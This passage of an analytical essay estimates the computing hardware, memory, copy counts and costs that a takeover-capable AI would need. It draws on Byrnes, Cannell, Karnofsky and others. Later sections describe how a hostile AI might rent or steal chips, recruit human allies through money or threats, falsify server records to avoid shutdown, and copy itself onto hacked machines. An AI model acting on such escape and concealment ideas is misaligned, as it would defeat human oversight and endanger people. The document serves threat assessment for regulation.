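Byrnes uses Carlsmith's method but ends up near the bottom of the range. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. This gives him 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second, so at 1 FLOP each the requirement is at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card when he wrote, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

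Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ very conservative because it is the computation needed to imitate neurons, and somebody who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for the chip. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication takes thousands of times as much work. In a 2025 addition, he gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to reproduce it perfectly, while less faithful versions had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. For this reason Byrnes would happily divide the brain's figure by another 100, but he offers no justification for that number and leaves the bound at 10¹⁴.

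His headline probabilities are:

- 75% that one gaming PC of January 2023 with an RTX 4090 is enough for human-level AI at human speed
- 85% that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 is enough for human-level AI at a fifth of human speed or more

Byrnes's figures cover only running the system, whereas his 2025 claim was about training it. He still uses von Neumann as the standard for human level. He also allows for three years of work on efficiency after the method becomes widely known, without much help from the AIs themselves.

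The three years matter for regulation because the first takeover-level AI could need a huge cluster even if Byrnes is right. Governments would then have some time to find the machines that run it. Byrnes doubts they would get even that, because people do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A start-up or a university group might discover the algorithm and bring it to human level on whatever machines it had. That is plausible for a new kind of algorithm, but much less so for language models, where the companies with the most chips have usually been ahead.

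Byrnes also lists ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and use brute force instead. People who expect a takeover-level AI to come from scaling up language models expect something like this, so the size of real models is a better guide for them than the brain.

### Much lower and much higher guesses

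Yudkowsky has suggested that far less computing power would be enough. In an exchange that Byrnes's post quotes, he says a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

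A typical home computer of 1995 performed about 10⁸ simple operations per second, a millionth of Byrnes's bound, and had perhaps 8 or 16 megabytes of memory. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. He doubts that the 16 megabytes a 286 can address would hold enough knowledge about a complicated world, and the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge each time it is needed. His memory objection applies equally to the 1995 machine.

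This disagreement matters little in practice. Nvidia had reportedly sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to individuals. If one of them is enough to run a takeover-level AI, controlling who runs such an AI would take something like totalitarian surveillance, and an even lower requirement would not make the problem much worse.

Chess is better evidence that the brain's figure is well above the minimum. A network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play far better than any person, whereas a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks it conceivable that something only as intelligent as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform people at both. Nobody knows whether research, hacking or persuasion can be done with as little computation as chess. If they can, an AI could be dangerous on much less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,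 because it wouldn't need to do everything else a brain does.

Byrnes cites a much higher estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus. In early 2023, the median of 108 forecasters there was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is about 3,600 RTX 4090s, or 300 H100s at peak speed. Byrnes thinks the estimate is too high by a factor of at least 3,000. Part of the difference may come from the definition, since the Metaculus test is much easier than matching von Neumann. The easier test could need more hardware because a gigantic language model might pass it by brute force, while matching von Neumann might require a better algorithm that also needs less computation.

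### How much a mind has to store

Chips calculate much faster than they read memory. An RTX 4090 can perform about 80 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. So a fast card is of little use if the AI has to use more stored information than the card can hold or read in time.

Byrnes's original estimate was that an adult brain stores 10 gigabytes or less, and he reached it by comparison with GPT-3:

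1. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 700 GB at 32 bits each. Byrnes guesses that it would still work nearly as well if compressed to 100 GB.
2. He guesses that this compressed model knows about 100 times as much vocabulary, celebrity gossip and other general knowledge as any person. A person's share would be about 1 GB.
3. About 10% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores knowledge of this kind. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 GB.

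As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB. Byrnes thinks this is, if anything, too much.

The result is strange because it means that 10¹⁴ synapses hold only about a thousandth of a bit each. Carlsmith cites estimates for a single synapse that range from a quarter of a bit to at least 4.7 bits, which would make 3 to 59 terabytes for the brain. Byrnes attributes the difference to synapses doing calculations as well as storing information. If a fact has to take part in 1,000 calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it, while a computer could store it once. The clearest case is the visual cortex, which seems to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas an image-recognition program learns this once and uses it everywhere.

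This explains how the number could be so low, but it isn't much evidence that it is, because the second step in the calculation is a guess about how much GPT-3 knows. A commenter on Byrnes's post also objects that Byrnes assumes a 2022 language model already stores everything that human-level language ability requires, which is close to what he is trying to show.

In June 2024, Byrnes weakened the claim to 100 GB or less after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text of those books would take up about 3 GB with good compression, but Peek could also memorise phone books, which are harder to compress.

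At the RTX 4090's bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second, the change has these consequences:

| Stored information | Complete reads per second | Cards with 24 GB needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 100 | 1 |
| 100 GB | 10 | 5 |
| 100 TB (one byte per synapse) | 0.01 | about 4,200 |

The middle row applies only if all the data is in memory that the card can read at full speed, and 100 GB doesn't fit on one card. The 76 GB that doesn't fit would have to sit in the PC's main memory, which the card reads at only about 32 GB per second, so reading it would take more than two seconds. Five cards could hold all the data and read it 50 times a second, since each card would read only its own fifth.

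A single card might still be enough if an argument by Byrnes is right. People often fail to see that a painting looks like an old drawing until a friend gives them a hint, so the brain evidently doesn't search its whole memory with every thought. If most knowledge goes unused at any given moment, a program could keep it in slower memory and fetch it when something else points to it.

Byrnes did not lower his 75% and 85% when he changed the memory figure. He explains in a footnote that his estimate already had enough slack to absorb the difference between 10 and 100 GB. He had also accepted a second correction, that a learning system may need far more capacity than its final useful knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right. He thinks this matters for less than 1% of the brain's activity, and that the rest of the time an AI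 could use a much smaller store containing only what it believes.

An AI that rarely consults the hypotheses can read them slowly, so it needs less bandwidth. It still needs the same capacity to store them, but ordinary PCs have terabytes of slow storage, so this may not be a serious obstacle. The literal claim that one graphics card is enough looks weaker than it did in 2023, but five gaming cards are no easier for a regulator to find than one.

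### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, a GPU programmer who has also studied neuroscience, thinks Byrnes's memory estimate is off by much more than a factor of ten. According to Byrnes, Cannell believes that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required, not the arithmetic. Counting synapses gives a similar number, since 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. Running the trained system would take just as many.

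In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell estimates that in 30 years a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP and moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in and out of memory, or about one operation per byte. It can do both at the same rate because each synapse both stores and calculates. A GPU keeps its memory separate from its arithmetic units and can perform 100 to 1,000 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. An H100, which can perform about 300, would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle on work that needs only one operation per byte.

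Language models can reduce the memory bandwidth needed per conversation by sharing each read of the weights among many conversations, but a single AI thinking on its own can't do this. A commenter on Byrnes's post, making an argument similar to Cannell's, calculates that one brain-sized model would need 10¹⁴ bytes per second of memory bandwidth, equal to that of 100 RTX 4090s.

Byrnes would say that the AI can store the same knowledge in far less space. Cannell replies that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use. Computer graphics has a similar trade-off. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but the computer must use all of the network's parameters to compute a single point. With a larger data structure, organised like an index, it can find the point in a few steps. If the brain uses its enormous number of synapses to save computation, compressing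 its contents into 10 GB would raise the requirement well above 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Byrnes tests this against GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly and so should do much less thinking per FLOP than the brain. He assumes that a thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses the 10% of the cortex that deals with language and concepts. That comes to 10¹³ FLOP per second × 0.3 seconds, or 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so GPT-3 appears ten times as efficient as the brain.

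Byrnes's figure for GPT-3 is too low. The training formula gives about 10¹² FLOP per token, which cuts GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. If the whole brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Byrnes's range, the brain is more efficient by a similar factor. Because the inputs are so rough, the two are roughly equal. This still weakens Cannell's argument, which needs the brain to be far more efficient, but only if one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as a third of a second of human thought.

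Cannell and Byrnes agree that people are better than language models at working out how to do something unfamiliar, but they disagree about why. Cannell points out that the same amount of training computation can go into a brain-sized model that learns from one lifetime of experience, or into a model a hundred times smaller that learns from far more. He thinks current AI follows the second approach and as a result has more knowledge than any person but less fluid intelligence. Byrnes attributes the human advantage to a different learning algorithm and doesn't think it requires more storage. An AI that can improvise against human opposition may need a thousand chips if Cannell is right, or a handful if Byrnes is. Neither has decisive evidence, although Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after reading Cannell's comments on a draft.

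Even a thousand chips would not be easy to find. They would fit in about ten shipping containers, and satellites can reliably spot only sites with at least ten times as many chips.

### What current models need

If a takeover-level AI is developed from today's language models, the sizes of those models are more informative than synapse counts. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models of 2026 at about 1 TB each, which is too big for a standard server with eight H100s and 640 GB of memory. Holding one model would take 13 H100s or 42 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Eight of Nvidia's later H200s, with 141 GB each, would be just enough.

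Many large models use sparse activation. Each layer contains a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, and that each token passes through 32 billion of them. At ten tokens per second, which is Cannell's estimate of the speed of human thought, one copy needs:

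- arithmetic: 2 × 32 billion × 10 = 6.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than 1% of an RTX 4090's speed
- bandwidth: 32 GB × 10 = 320 GB per second, about a third of an RTX 4090's
- capacity: 1,000 GB, or 42 RTX 4090s

Sparse activation reduces the computation and memory reads needed for each token, but not the memory capacity, because the next token may need any of the experts. One gaming card would be fast enough to run this model but has too little memory to hold it. A server with more than 1 TB of ordinary main memory could hold the model and run it without an AI chip. A recent server processor with twelve memory channels can read about 460 GB per second, which would allow up to 14 tokens per second. This would be enough to run one copy, but not to serve thousands of customers well.

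The example also shows that the brain's FLOP/s are a weak guide to what a takeover-level AI would need. A model like this runs on less than a hundredth of Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and current models are not takeover-level. More arithmetic per second would let them think faster or make more attempts at a problem, but that might not be enough to make them takeover-level.

Developers can also shrink the weights by storing each one with fewer bits. A trillion parameters take 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits, which would fit in the eight-chip server. Rounding the weights makes the model less accurate, and the loss grows quickly at very low precision. Byrnes's guess that GPT-3 could shrink from 700 GB to 100 GB implies about 4.6 bits per parameter. Some developers already release their models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights, so there may be less left to gain than these figures suggest.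 Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, can save much more, though the small model usually lacks some of the large one's ability.

Long tasks need memory beyond the weights. As a language model reads and writes, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. A model that has 60 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A task of 100,000 tokens then takes 25 GB. A full day of output at ten tokens per second is 864,000 tokens and takes about 210 GB, more than Byrnes allows for everything a person knows.

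Newer designs reduce working memory by storing fewer numbers per token, and an AI can also save notes to a disk and clear the rest from working memory. But while copies of an AI can share one set of weights, each copy needs its own working memory because it is processing something different. For an AI that plans over weeks, working memory could matter more than the size of the model.

Byrnes expects the equivalent in a brain-like AI to be small, because the AI would have to track the recent activity of only about 20 billion cortical neurons. But even one byte per neuron would take 20 GB, nearly all the memory on a gaming graphics card, so his estimate depends on the AI not having to track neurons individually.

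### Why training takes more memory

To run a model, a computer needs the weights and the working memory. To train one by the usual method, it also needs, for every weight:

- a gradient, which is the direction and size of the next correction
- two running averages of past gradients, which keep the corrections steady
- a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny corrections don't disappear in rounding

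A common training setup uses 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with one or two for running the model. The computer must also store the intermediate results of each forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Running the 8-billion-parameter model from the first section takes 8 GB, which fits on a gaming card, but training it takes 128 GB before counting intermediate results. The same figure for the trillion-parameter model is 16 TB, which requires 200 H100s, compared with 13 to run it. This difference is one reason Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible safeguard.

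Two hundred chips is still far fewer than the 10,000 or 100,000 that Barnett gives for a frontier training run. Developers use so many because they want to finish in months. Training the trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two hundred H100s at 40% of their peak speed could do this in about 14 months. For a developer who can wait that long, the minimum number of chips set by memory is therefore much lower than the size of today's clusters suggests.

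Running an AI could also require as much memory as training it. Today's models mostly stop changing their weights after training, but Byrnes thinks a real AGI would have to keep learning while it works. If it learned by today's method, a model with 10 billion parameters would need 160 GB to run instead of 10 GB, too much for one gaming card. He expects a brain-like AI to learn by a different method, whose memory needs nobody can yet calculate.

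## How many copies a takeover would need

A human-level AI on a single gaming card would be about as dangerous as one brilliant person with an internet connection. To overpower governments it would probably need help, most simply from more copies of itself. How many it needs depends on how fast and how capable each copy is. A copy that thinks five times as fast as a person and works around the clock does about as much work as 20 people on 40-hour weeks. A copy that can find security holes no human could find may be more useful than any number of copies that can't. The AI also needn't pay for all of its hardware if it can take over existing machines.

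### Karnofsky's copy count

Karnofsky gives a well-known estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He leaves superintelligence aside and supposes that around 2036 someone trains a single AI that can do anything a person can do by working remotely from a computer. Then he asks how many copies the same computing power could run. He adapts his inputs from Cotra's report:

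- **Running one copy:** 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Cotra's central estimate.
- **Training:** 10³⁰ FLOP. This is ten times what Cotra expected to be available in 2036, and the short-horizon anchor gives it about a 30% chance of being enough.
- **Running time for the same computation:** 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He thinks there could soon be billions of copies, because they could earn money to rent more machines and could also research ways to run themselves more efficiently.

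A reader objected that the developer might have spent its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky answered that a company able to raise the money for a speculative project should be able to raise at least as much again once the project has worked. Falling prices would also soon let somebody afford twice the computation. The objection mostly disappears if the developer owns its chips, because it can run copies on them when training ends.

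The more computation a dangerous AI takes to train, the later the first one will arrive, but by this calculation its developer will also be able to run more copies on the first day. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher count than his own. With 10³⁵ FLOP for training, near the middle of her combined distribution, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run each copy, the count is 3 trillion.

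### When training is cheap relative to running

Everything in this calculation depends on the ratio between the FLOP for training and the FLOP for running one copy for a year. For language models, the size of the model cancels out of the training and inference formulas, which leaves:

copies for a year ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens one copy processes in a year

A developer whose AI learns from little experience can run few copies of it. Byrnes expects AI that learns roughly as people do. A person takes about 20 years to grow up and thinks at much the same speed throughout, so training such an AI would take about as much computation as running it for 20 years. The same computation could run only about 20 copies for a year, compared with Karnofsky's figure of 300 million.

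Twenty copies are much less frightening than 300 million, but the computing budget is also tiny. At Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years of computation comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which a hundred H100s could perform in under three weeks if the work can be split among them. Anyone who can afford that can probably find hardware for many more copies. With a low ratio, however, the AI has to acquire that hardware, and defenders might notice.

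Today's language models fall in between. The following is illustrative arithmetic, with an assumed model and not a real one. Take the largest published training estimate, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and suppose it produced a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second:

- one copy: 2 × 100 billion × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- one copy for a year: 10¹³ × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP
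- copies for a year: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.2 × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.6 million

The assumed model is probably too small for its training budget. By the training formula, using that budget would take more than 800 trillion tokens, far more text than developers are known to use. If the model had ten times as many active parameters, the number of copies would fall to 160,000.

| Case | Training FLOP | FLOP/s per copy | Copies for a year |
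|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| Language model, 100 billion active parameters | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.6 million |
| Language model, 1 trillion active parameters | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| Human-like learner | 6 × 10²² | 10¹⁴ | 20 |

These counts are based only on arithmetic speed, and memory limits could reduce them a lot. The 145,000 H100s that could finish such a training run in 100 days are fast enough to run 5.8 million copies of the smaller model at once, or 40 per chip. But if each copy has 100,000 tokens of work in progress and needs 25 GB to store it, as in the example in the previous section, each chip has room for at most three copies, even before counting the memory needed for the model's weights. The same chips could then run fewer than half a million copies.

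### Cannell's hundred terawatts

Cannell approaches the question from the other end, by asking how much thinking it would take to beat humanity. In the debate that followed his 2023 criticism of Yudkowsky, he supposed that the best possible design for human-level AI on GPUs would need 10 of them, and 10 kilowatts, to rival one brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he argues that a superintelligence able to clearly overpower humanity is, almost by definition, something with more intelligence than humanity. He sets this at 10 billion brains:

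- 10 billion × 10 GPUs = 100 billion GPUs
- 10 billion × 10 kW = 100 terawatts

This is about five times as much power as humanity gets from all energy sources today, and Cannell concludes that nothing like this can happen soon. Yudkowsky has argued that far better hardware than the brain is physically possible, which Cannell takes to mean a roughly millionfold improvement from nanotechnology. That would reduce the totals to the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts. But Cannell doesn't expect this improvement, because he thinks living cells are already close to the best nanotechnology physics allows.

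One critic replied that 10 billion brains is too many by a factor of at least 100,000. The critic thought 10 million would probably be enough, and that an AI could manage with far fewer because it wouldn't waste effort as people do when they coordinate through a global economy. At Cannell's ratio, 10 million human-equivalents need 100 million GPUs and 100 gigawatts. If the factor of 100,000 is right, a takeover would need only 100,000 human-equivalents, which take 1 million GPUs and 1 gigawatt.

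Cannell doesn't accept that economies are so inefficient, but he concedes that taking over the world would probably require less than his 100 terawatts. That figure is for the intellectual work of inventing a much better kind of computer, which he compares to all the work that has gone into today's chip factories. He uses it to argue against one particular story, in which an AI only slightly smarter than people redesigns itself and its hardware within days, rather than to estimate what a takeover would need.

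Another commenter pointed out that most human brains are busy stacking shelves, driving, playing games or resting, and that a few per cent of the economy goes to military conflict. An attacker doesn't have to outthink all of them. The commenter also noted that on many important tasks no number of average people can replace one expert. Millions of mediocre copies might therefore fail where a few excellent ones would succeed, so simple multiplication could give a number that is too high or too low. The critic seems right that 10 billion is too high, but nobody in the exchange gave any basis for the figure of 10 million.

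Cannell also rejects the lower totals. The commenter habryka claimed that an AI could build "a brain the size of a factory" and that the output of one power plant would easily be enough to disempower humanity. Cannell answered that 1 gigawatt could power about a million GPUs, and that even 100,000 copies of the model such a machine might produce wouldn't easily disempower humanity. In 2023 he thought that machine was years away, because Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 high-end data-centre GPUs a year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. Cannell's estimate of 1 kilowatt per GPU was about right, but he underestimated how soon that much hardware would be available.

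The number of copies has also passed 100,000. In the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* guesses that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. They didn't take over, but this is weak support for Cannell, because GPT-5 was not a human-level AI and its instances weren't working together against anybody.

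### Hardware that people have already built

The same page argues that the number of copies will rarely be the bottleneck. Getting computers to do something at all is the hard part, and doing it fast and in volume comes soon afterwards. For example, only the most expensive machines could recognise speech or draw three-dimensional scenes in real time at first, but ordinary ones could within a few years. The authors therefore expect little time to pass between when a million instances could take over and when a million are running. They also expect an AI to use humans' computers, factories and laboratories for as long as it needs them, so it wouldn't have to build its own supply chain first.

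*What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016), written for the research group AI Impacts, is an early estimate of how many minds an AI could run if it seized all the world's computing hardware. Grace put that hardware at between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Published estimates for one human brain ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. The median implied between a hundred and a thousand or so extra minds, and even the lowest estimate implied fewer than 100 million, or about 1% of the world's population. Grace compared the median result to a company spending a few hundred million dollars a year on wages, which she judged impressive but not enough to dwarf everything else going on in the world.

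The stock of hardware has since grown greatly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, 17.1 million by early 2026, and says AI data centres were using 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025.

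Roughly 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the middle of 2025, which is also the lower end of Epoch AI's range. Over the following year, the peak computing power of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. That makes about 31 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. The unit compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The underlying data, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, cover only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers and don't subtract retired chips. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

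| Hardware for one human-equivalent | How many 31 million H100s could run |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Grace's median) | 31,000 |
| 10 GPUs (Cannell) | 3 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | 31 million |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Karnofsky) | 310 million |

The rows in FLOP/s assume 16-bit peak speed and enough memory. If 10 million human-equivalents are enough for a takeover, the world's AI chips could already run that many, going by Carlsmith's or Karnofsky's figure. Going by Cannell's, the stock would have to grow about threefold, to 100 million chips. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, the world is on pace for about 200 million chips by the end of 2028.

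The number of copies the world can host is growing even faster than total FLOP/s. Li finds that capacity for running AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6 times. The measure assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Such requests depend heavily on memory and the links between chips, and Nvidia's newest chips improved on both. The capacity is theoretical, however, and in a test with one large model, Kimi K3, the newest chips delivered only about half of what the measure predicted. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the next generation of chips should bring a smaller improvement.

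### Renting, stealing and staying hidden

No AI is likely to get all of the world's chips, so it is more useful to estimate how many it could obtain before anyone stopped it. In a second essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell put the world's high-end GPUs at under a million and guessed that about 10% of them were available to rent at any one time. Renting every one would have cost more than $1 million an hour. He added that an AI can't rent or hack a computer thousands of times larger than the one that trained it, because none exists. He also noted that the owners of very large systems watch them closely.

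Ten per cent of the chips running at the end of 2025 would be 1.2 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had when Cannell wrote. The share available to rent may now be below 10%. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A rogue AI would have to bid against companies like these. But even 1% of the running chips is over 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run more than 10,000 human-equivalents using Cannell's figure and over a million using Karnofsky's.

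Theft could provide more compute, because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But an AI trying to break into these companies would face some of the best security teams anywhere, and the companies could switch the machines off once they noticed the break-in.

Karnofsky thinks this threat of being switched off is the AIs' main problem, and that they could solve it with what he calls an AI headquarters, a place where they can run servers safely. Human allies might rent the property and the machines, so that the operation looks like a trading firm from outside. The AIs might recruit these allies with money, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. Alternatively, copies inside an AI company could use its servers as the headquarters and falsify the records of what those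 servers were doing. He thinks a relatively modest amount of safe property could house a huge population of AIs. Governments might hesitate to attack a headquarters that had weapons and human supporters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

Limiting the number of AIs doesn't necessarily help. If people restrict human-level AI to a small part of the world's computers, a single AI that escaped could copy itself onto rented or hacked servers among the rest and face little competition for them. Carl Shulman, an AI researcher whom Karnofsky quotes, describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". For a regulator, the number of chips in existence can therefore matter more than the number currently running dangerous AI.

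### What opponents and physical work add

The number of copies needed also depends on how strong the opposition is. Cannell argues that every year without a sudden takeoff makes a takeover harder, because people with AI assistants become harder to outcompete. If so, a number of human-level copies that would have been enough in 2023 might not be enough in 2030.

Rival AIs could be a bigger obstacle to a takeover than human institutions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If a hostile AI took control of all of it, others would still have six to nine times as much. Much of that runs recommendation systems and weaker models, so not all of it would be useful for defence straight away. The five AI developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world total.

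Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AIs would offer people much protection. If AIs in general have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with each other, he says, the relevant comparison is between the resources of all AIs and those of all humans. Readers objected that AIs from different companies might disagree as much as people do, and that even a small difference in goals could break up an alliance. He replied that there is no clear answer, but that AIs developed by very similar methods have a reasonably high chance of resembling each other more than they resemble humans. Whether AIs from different companies would side with each other may be the biggest uncertainty in estimating how many copies a takeover would need. If they would, an attacker could start with most of the world's frontier AI on its side, but if not, it may have to fight opponents as capable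 as itself and several times as numerous.

Physical work also limits how much extra copies can speed up a takeover. Someone still has to move parts, run experiments and build equipment, and faster thinking speeds this up only so much. If a tenth of the time a plan would take human planners is physical work that can't be hurried, even an unlimited number of copies could finish the plan at most ten times as fast. This limit would barely affect a takeover that relied on hacking and persuasion, but it would slow one that needed a robot army almost from the start. A hardware estimate based only on the number of minds leaves out this limit, so it probably makes a takeover by robot army look easier than it is.

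### Self-sufficiency

An AI that defeated humanity would still run on chips that wear out and power from a grid that people maintain. Self-sufficiency is the ability to maintain the supply of both without people. AI chips last several years. If they last five on average, a population of AIs running on 31 million H100s would need about 6 million replacements a year to avoid shrinking. Making them requires mines, chemical plants, lithography machines and the factories that supply all of these, and most of this work requires physical labor as well as thinking.

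This could be a much higher requirement than winning a conflict, because an attacker can win by threatening people or disabling what they depend on, without being able to make chips. Robots would also need computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the power and chip industries and their suppliers need 10 million manual workers, and that robots replace all of them. If one gaming card can control a robot, the total is 10 million cards, which together have less than 3% of the speed of the world's AI chips. If each robot needs 10,000 GPUs, the figure at which the AI in Byrnes's empty-Earth scenario fails, the total is 100 billion GPUs. The number of robots matters less here than the computation needed to control each one, and nobody knows how much a robot that can repair a power station would need.

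The AI may not have to be self-sufficient when it takes over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to start from the existing industrial base, using today's robots to build better robot factories, or DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needs people. They point out that humans built a technological civilisation starting from nothing. Cannell thinks people would remain useful as efficient general-purpose robots long after AI had taken the better-paid intellectual jobs, so he expects a power-seeking AI to prefer covert control over killing everyone. In either case, human workers could keep the power stations running for years after people had lost control, and the AI would need only enough hardware to take over and control those workers.

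People may also meet the higher requirement on the AI's behalf. Karnofsky expects that, by default, companies will put AIs in charge of large numbers of robots, vehicles and possibly weapons because it is profitable, while any hostile AIs behave well and wait. The longer those AIs wait, the less they would have to build themselves.

The need to keep itself running after an attack would only deter an AI that cares about its own future and plans well. An AI that miscalculated, or that was pursuing a short-term goal, could attack even if it couldn't sustain itself afterwards.

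## What it would cost

An AI that steals its hardware doesn't pay for it, but somebody has to pay for training the AI first. Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, so a FLOP count converts directly into dollars:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the useful work one chip does in an hour. For an H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, this is 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.4 million at the common rule of thumb of $2 per chip-hour. In October 2026, the going rate was closer to $2.74.

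| Training FLOP | Where the number comes from | At $2 an hour | At $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² | Human-like learner (Byrnes's upper limit) | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| 10²⁴ | One brain over 32 years | $1.4 million | $1.9 million |
| 10²⁶ | A fifth of Grok 4's training | $140 million | $190 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | $700 million | $960 million |
| 10²⁸ | Cotra's lifetime anchor | $14 billion | $19 billion |
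| 10³¹ | Cotra's short-horizon anchor | $14 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 10³⁵ | Near the middle of Cotra's combined distribution | $140,000 trillion | $190,000 trillion |

The world economy produced $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At $2 an hour, 10³⁵ FLOP would cost about 1,200 times that. But Cotra's numbers are for the algorithms of 2020.

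### The price of a chip-hour

The price of renting an H100 fell sharply for two years and then stopped falling. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average market price of $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and about $2.80 in late 2025. Prices for longer contracts were lowest in October 2025, at $1.45 to $1.95, and had risen to between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026.

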